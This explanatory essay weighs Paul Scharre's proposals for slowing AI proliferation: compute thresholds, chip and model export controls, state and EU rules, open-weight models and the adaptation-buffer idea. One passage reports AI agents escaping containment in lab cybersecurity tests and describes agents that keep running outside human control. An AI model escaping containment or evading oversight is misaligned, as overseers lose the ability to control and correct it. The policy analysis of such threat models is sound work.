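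In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre argued that AI and automation will benefit weaker forces more than stronger ones, because drones are cheap and software spreads easily. A fighter jet costs $50 million to $100 million, while a small drone provides some air power for a tiny fraction of that. His best example comes from the Black Sea, where Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on small boats packed with explosives and sank or damaged several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. He says this "basically neutralised" the Russian fleet there.

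The Black Sea case is strong evidence that cheap hardware helps the weak, but weaker evidence that the spread of AI does. As Scharre says elsewhere in the interview, people steer most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control. Autonomy could even favor the stronger side. Ten thousand drones now need about ten thousand operators, whereas one person might launch a swarm of a hundred autonomous ones. Once the number of operators no longer limits the number of drones, the advantage goes to whoever can build, transport and maintain the most, which is usually the richer country.

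Rodriguez asked Scharre whether cheaper weapons would lead to more wars, including wars started by small groups. He saw arguments both ways. Leaders can count an enemy's tanks but cannot inspect its algorithms, so they may misjudge who is stronger, and people often overestimate what AI can do. But better surveillance makes a surprise attack harder to prepare. Soldiers in Ukraine report that drones overhead prevent either side from massing troops for an assault, which helps keep the front line still.

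He worries less about drone swarms than about the possibility that AI will "democratise violence" on an extreme scale, by helping people design biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks on power grids and water treatment plants. He thinks the worst outcomes are probably unlikely, but doesn't want to risk them.

The leaders' better models offer some protection against cyberattacks. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use these models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Defenders would have about half a year before open-weight models caught up, by Epoch AI's estimate. Scharre agrees that AI could help defenders find and fix flaws, and that software written by AI may eventually contain fewer of them. But many organizations don't install available fixes. Attackers may also be more willing to release an unpredictable program than defenders are to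 run one on their own networks.

A lead in AI capability is less useful against biological weapons. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one. Protection may instead come from the difficulty of laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

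The trial is good evidence that not everyone who can download a model can carry out its instructions. The evidence is weaker for the models of late 2026, which are more capable than those in the trial, and a study of this size could miss a modest benefit. The trial also doesn't cover people with laboratory training, who already have the hands-on skill and often the equipment. A state program or a group with a few trained biologists therefore probably has more to gain from a freely available model than an amateur does.

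## The regulation Scharre proposes and the case against it

Much of Scharre's argument for regulation depends on the fact that a developer cannot take back a published model, even if it later turns out to help people make biological weapons. In his worst-case scenario, a model is free to download before anyone has shown that it is dangerous, and governments can then do almost nothing about its spread. He concludes that waiting for concrete harm will "almost certainly" mean regulating too late.

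Scharre also favors acting early because governments make policy more slowly than AI improves, and because nobody can reliably tell before training what a frontier model will be able to do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raises the same worry about speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He argues that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses" in the several years that Congress can take to act. He also thinks that the transparency laws and chip export controls that safety advocates have mostly asked for so far are not enough.

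### What Scharre asks for

Scharre wants governments to build a regulatory framework now, with compute as a main point of control. He proposes export controls on chips, rules that make cloud companies check who their customers are, and a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. He expects these measures to slow proliferation but not stop it, so he would also regulate trained models, including through export controls on some of them.

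Scharre outlines the regulation but doesn't specify which models to control or what a developer should have to do beyond notifying the government. He says he is not trying to resolve the conflict between making AI available for good uses and keeping it from people who would misuse it.

Compute has practical advantages over other things a government might regulate. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, points out that a developer can estimate compute before training and a regulator can verify it afterward. Tests of dangerous abilities can be run only once a model exists. Since only expensive training runs cross a high threshold, the rule does not affect most universities and small companies.

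### The 10^26 FLOP example

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. Officials chose that threshold because no publicly known model had reached it. They had no evidence that models became dangerous at that point. Scharre expected future regulators to learn from the reports what such models could do.

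He projected that a developer would first cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold in early 2024, at a cost of about $155 million. Better chips alone would reduce the cost of a run that size to $30 million by 2029. With better algorithms as well, matching the 2024 model's capabilities would cost only about $10 million in 2026 and less than $1 million in 2028. By late 2028, matching them would take a run of just 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold.

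A government can respond by lowering the threshold, raising it or leaving it alone. The table gives the relevant quantities, calculated from Scharre's rates.

| Year | Cost of a 10^26 FLOP run | Compute needed to match the 10^26 FLOP model of early 2024 | Cost of matching it | Compute of the frontier model | Cost of the frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $155 million | 10^26 | $155 million | 2.3 × 10^26 | $280 million |
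| 2026 | $80 million | 1.4 × 10^25 | $11 million | 2.4 × 10^27 | $1.5 billion |
| 2028 | $41 million | 1.9 × 10^24 | $0.8 million | 2.6 × 10^28 | $9 billion |

Lowering the threshold makes sense if models at the 2024 level prove dangerous, for example by helping people develop biological weapons. The threshold would then have to fall as fast as the compute needed to train such models. By 2028 it would cover runs costing less than $1 million, which many universities and small firms can afford, so the rule would no longer spare small organizations, one of its main attractions.

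If regulators want to watch only the most advanced models, they can raise the threshold about tenfold every two years. The rule would then cover a handful of rich companies, and models with a capability that worried officials one year would soon fall outside it.

The case for leaving the threshold at 10^26 FLOP is less obvious. Scharre projects frontier models of 10^28 FLOP by the late 2020s, and algorithmic progress would take about five more years to make the same performance possible with 10^26. A fixed threshold would therefore cover anyone who tried to reproduce a 2028 frontier model until about 2033. By then a training run at the threshold would cost about $8 million, so the rule would apply to much smaller developers than it did at first.

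A government could also combine these approaches by setting different thresholds for different dangers. Biden's order partly did this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

DeepSeek-V3 is an early test of the example. It has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. At Scharre's rates, a GPT-4 equivalent would need 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024. DeepSeek-V3 was better than GPT-4, and training it took about a thirtieth of the compute that would have triggered a report.

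### What governments adopted

President Trump revoked Biden's order when he took office in January 2025. This ended the federal reporting duty just as developers were beginning to train models above the threshold, so officials never built up the record Scharre had hoped for. The Commerce Department proposed identity checks on cloud customers in January 2024 but had not completed the rule when Biden left office. The department's November 2026 rule on overseas data centers has a similar aim but works by licensing the chips.

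The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the closest that controls on trained models came to adoption. The rule, which was later abandoned, would have regulated chips and also required a license to send most countries the parameters of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models, so even if it had been enforced, it would have done little about the problem Scharre stressed most.

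The exemption was consistent with official thinking at the time. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models, but advised the government to monitor them and prepare to act.

Reporting duties remain in force in the EU. Its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Since August 2026 it has been able to restrict a model's market access and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

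California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which defined the models it covered partly by compute, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations but imposes lighter duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days and New York within 72 hours.

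Under the two state laws, officials and the public learn more about frontier models, but developers can still publish the models. Lawmakers have thus adopted the part of Scharre's proposal that informs governments but largely left out the part meant to slow the spread of finished models.

The reaction abroad to a U.S. intervention against one model suggests another drawback of such controls. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* recounts that Washington blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. Other countries worried mainly that the United States held a "kill switch" over technology they relied on, and less about what the model could do. This gives them a reason to build their own models or adopt open-weight ones that nobody can switch off.

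### Later advice from researchers at CNAS

Scharre's colleagues have since put more weight on preparing for dangerous AI than on slowing its spread. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) agree with him that a wait-and-see approach will often fail because defenses take time to build. They want the government to be able to notice new risks, change policy quickly and respond to accidents. They would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, the lead agency on AI risk and fund it adequately. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

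Egan and colleagues are more cautious than Scharre about mandatory rules. They want officials to prepare a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing, for use if voluntary cooperation proves inadequate. Part of the reason is that the Trump administration opposes heavy regulation. But they also fear that a disaster could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power, and they present preparation as a way to protect the industry.

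*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) covers the models that American rules on developers do not reach. At least seven Chinese companies now produce capable models and release them with open weights. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. When he wrote, the department had published only three, all weeks or months late. He argues that governments should judge these models by what they can do, because a model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous even if an American one is better.

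That is a useful correction to how people discuss Scharre's numbers. A lag of two or three years measures relative power, not whether the model now available to attackers can break into the network of a hospital or water company. But Remler's remedies are mostly warnings and tests, and they come after the model is public. In September 2026, CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) still listed the regulation of Chinese open models among Washington's major upcoming decisions.

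CNAS's *Sovereign Agents* (2026), by Ben Hayum with Egan and Withers, considers AI agents that keep themselves running outside human control. It came out after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests that summer. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI program, lists CNAS's recommendations as safety frameworks that cover such agents, mandatory transparency and incident reporting, secure places to test the agents, and legal liability for anyone who releases one.

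Most of this extends Scharre's advice, but liability would be an addition. The law would make developers pay for the consequences of a release instead of forbidding it, which might discourage careless publication without a list of banned models. Liability would work poorly against a foreign company with no assets in the United States. Agents of this kind would also strengthen the case for checking cloud customers, because they would have to get computing power from somewhere to keep running.

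### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger, older ones, and developers can improve a model after its main training run with little extra compute. A fixed compute threshold will therefore miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones.

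Reasoning models have made her objection stronger. Nicholas Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that laws based on the size of the main training run may become less effective as developers find other ways to improve models. Figures from Egan and colleagues show how large such improvements can be. GPT-4 scored 36 percent on a test of PhD-level questions in 2023, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77 percent a year later. Epoch AI has since estimated that GPT-5, which scored 85 percent, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was released a few months earlier.

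Lawyers can fix some of this by counting compute differently. The EU's count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so it captures some of the compute used in distillation. But it stops at deployment, so it leaves out the compute a model uses to reason when responding to users.

Defenders of thresholds reply that nobody should treat them as a measure of danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend using compute as an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and then testing those models to decide what the developer must do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes the same view and adds that the law needs a way to update the threshold. Scharre also calls training compute a useful trigger for scrutiny and accepts that harm comes from a model's capabilities.

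This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models, since a false alarm means some testing and paperwork for the developer. It does little about dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because they never get the closer look. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the rule. New abilities have usually appeared first at companies that spend heavily on compute, so a threshold is a reasonable way to spot them early. It works poorly for tracking who gets those abilities afterward, because by Scharre's calculation later models need far less compute to match them.

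None of this refutes his claim that compute controls slow proliferation without stopping it. Distillation and better training methods make the delay shorter than he estimated. Reasoning models partly offset this because they do much of their computation at run time, so running them takes more chips, which chip controls still restrict.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose avoiding the problem by regulating companies that spend a great deal on AI research and development, instead of regulating models. The rules would then cover a company's security, its internal use of unreleased models and any new training methods it adopts. California and New York already take this approach in part by adding a revenue test to the compute threshold.

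This proposal seems better than a compute threshold alone for regulating the few companies at the frontier. They are easier to identify than the right number of operations, and they can't escape their duties by training a model more efficiently. But the proposal helps less with proliferation. A spending test would exempt developers who reproduce frontier capabilities more cheaply a year or two later, and a revenue test could miss a company like DeepSeek, which a hedge fund finances. Scharre would still need his rules on trained models to reach these developers.

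### Open models and the value of delay

Even if restrictions on open models worked, they would have drawbacks. Open models let researchers examine a system's parameters directly, and they give start-ups an alternative to buying access from a few large companies. Scharre acknowledges both benefits, which would be more valuable under the oligopoly he forecasts. He notes that a public research cloud could give academics more computing power but would not change the trend in costs. It also would not give them the parameters of the leading companies' models.

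The dispute is partly about which models to restrict. Scharre would restrict only some, so most open research could continue. But officials would have to identify the dangerous models before release, and he has argued that their abilities are hard to predict. A rule that required testing a finished model before publication would be easier to defend than one based on the compute used to train it.

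Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case against restriction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that nonproliferation will fail because the knowledge needed to build powerful models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also think trying to enforce it would make society more brittle. If only a few companies could supply AI, a flaw in one of their models would affect a large share of users, and defenders who had counted on restriction would be unprepared when restriction failed. They recommend investing in resilience instead, such as by fixing software faster and protecting the other places an attack would hit. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), which they wrote with Rishi Bommasani, calls societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

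Their prediction of failure is the weaker objection, since Scharre never expected restriction to stop the spread. He even allows that wide access to the models may not be a problem if society builds defenses against the danger. The point about brittleness is more serious, because his proposal estimates how many years controls might gain but has no plan for using them. If nobody uses that time, the controls will only postpone the harm.

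Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, offers a way to combine the two positions. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer." Governments and companies can use that time to study the capability and strengthen their defenses against it.

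At Scharre's rates, the length of this buffer depends heavily on open releases. A group with $1 million would have to wait almost four years before it could afford to train a match for the 10^26 FLOP model of early 2024. If another developer openly releases an equivalent model after six months, the wait is six months. Rules on release could therefore protect the buffer better than compute rules that apply to the group, but only if they covered every developer able to produce such a model.

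American rules on weights do not slow the spread of the best open models, because Chinese companies publish them. Chip controls can at least slow those companies down, and so delay the free models that everyone else downloads. If the controls held, they might lengthen the buffer before new capabilities spread more than a ban on American open releases would. Washington adopted the controls to hold back China's armed forces, but they would then also give hospitals and water companies around the world more time to prepare.
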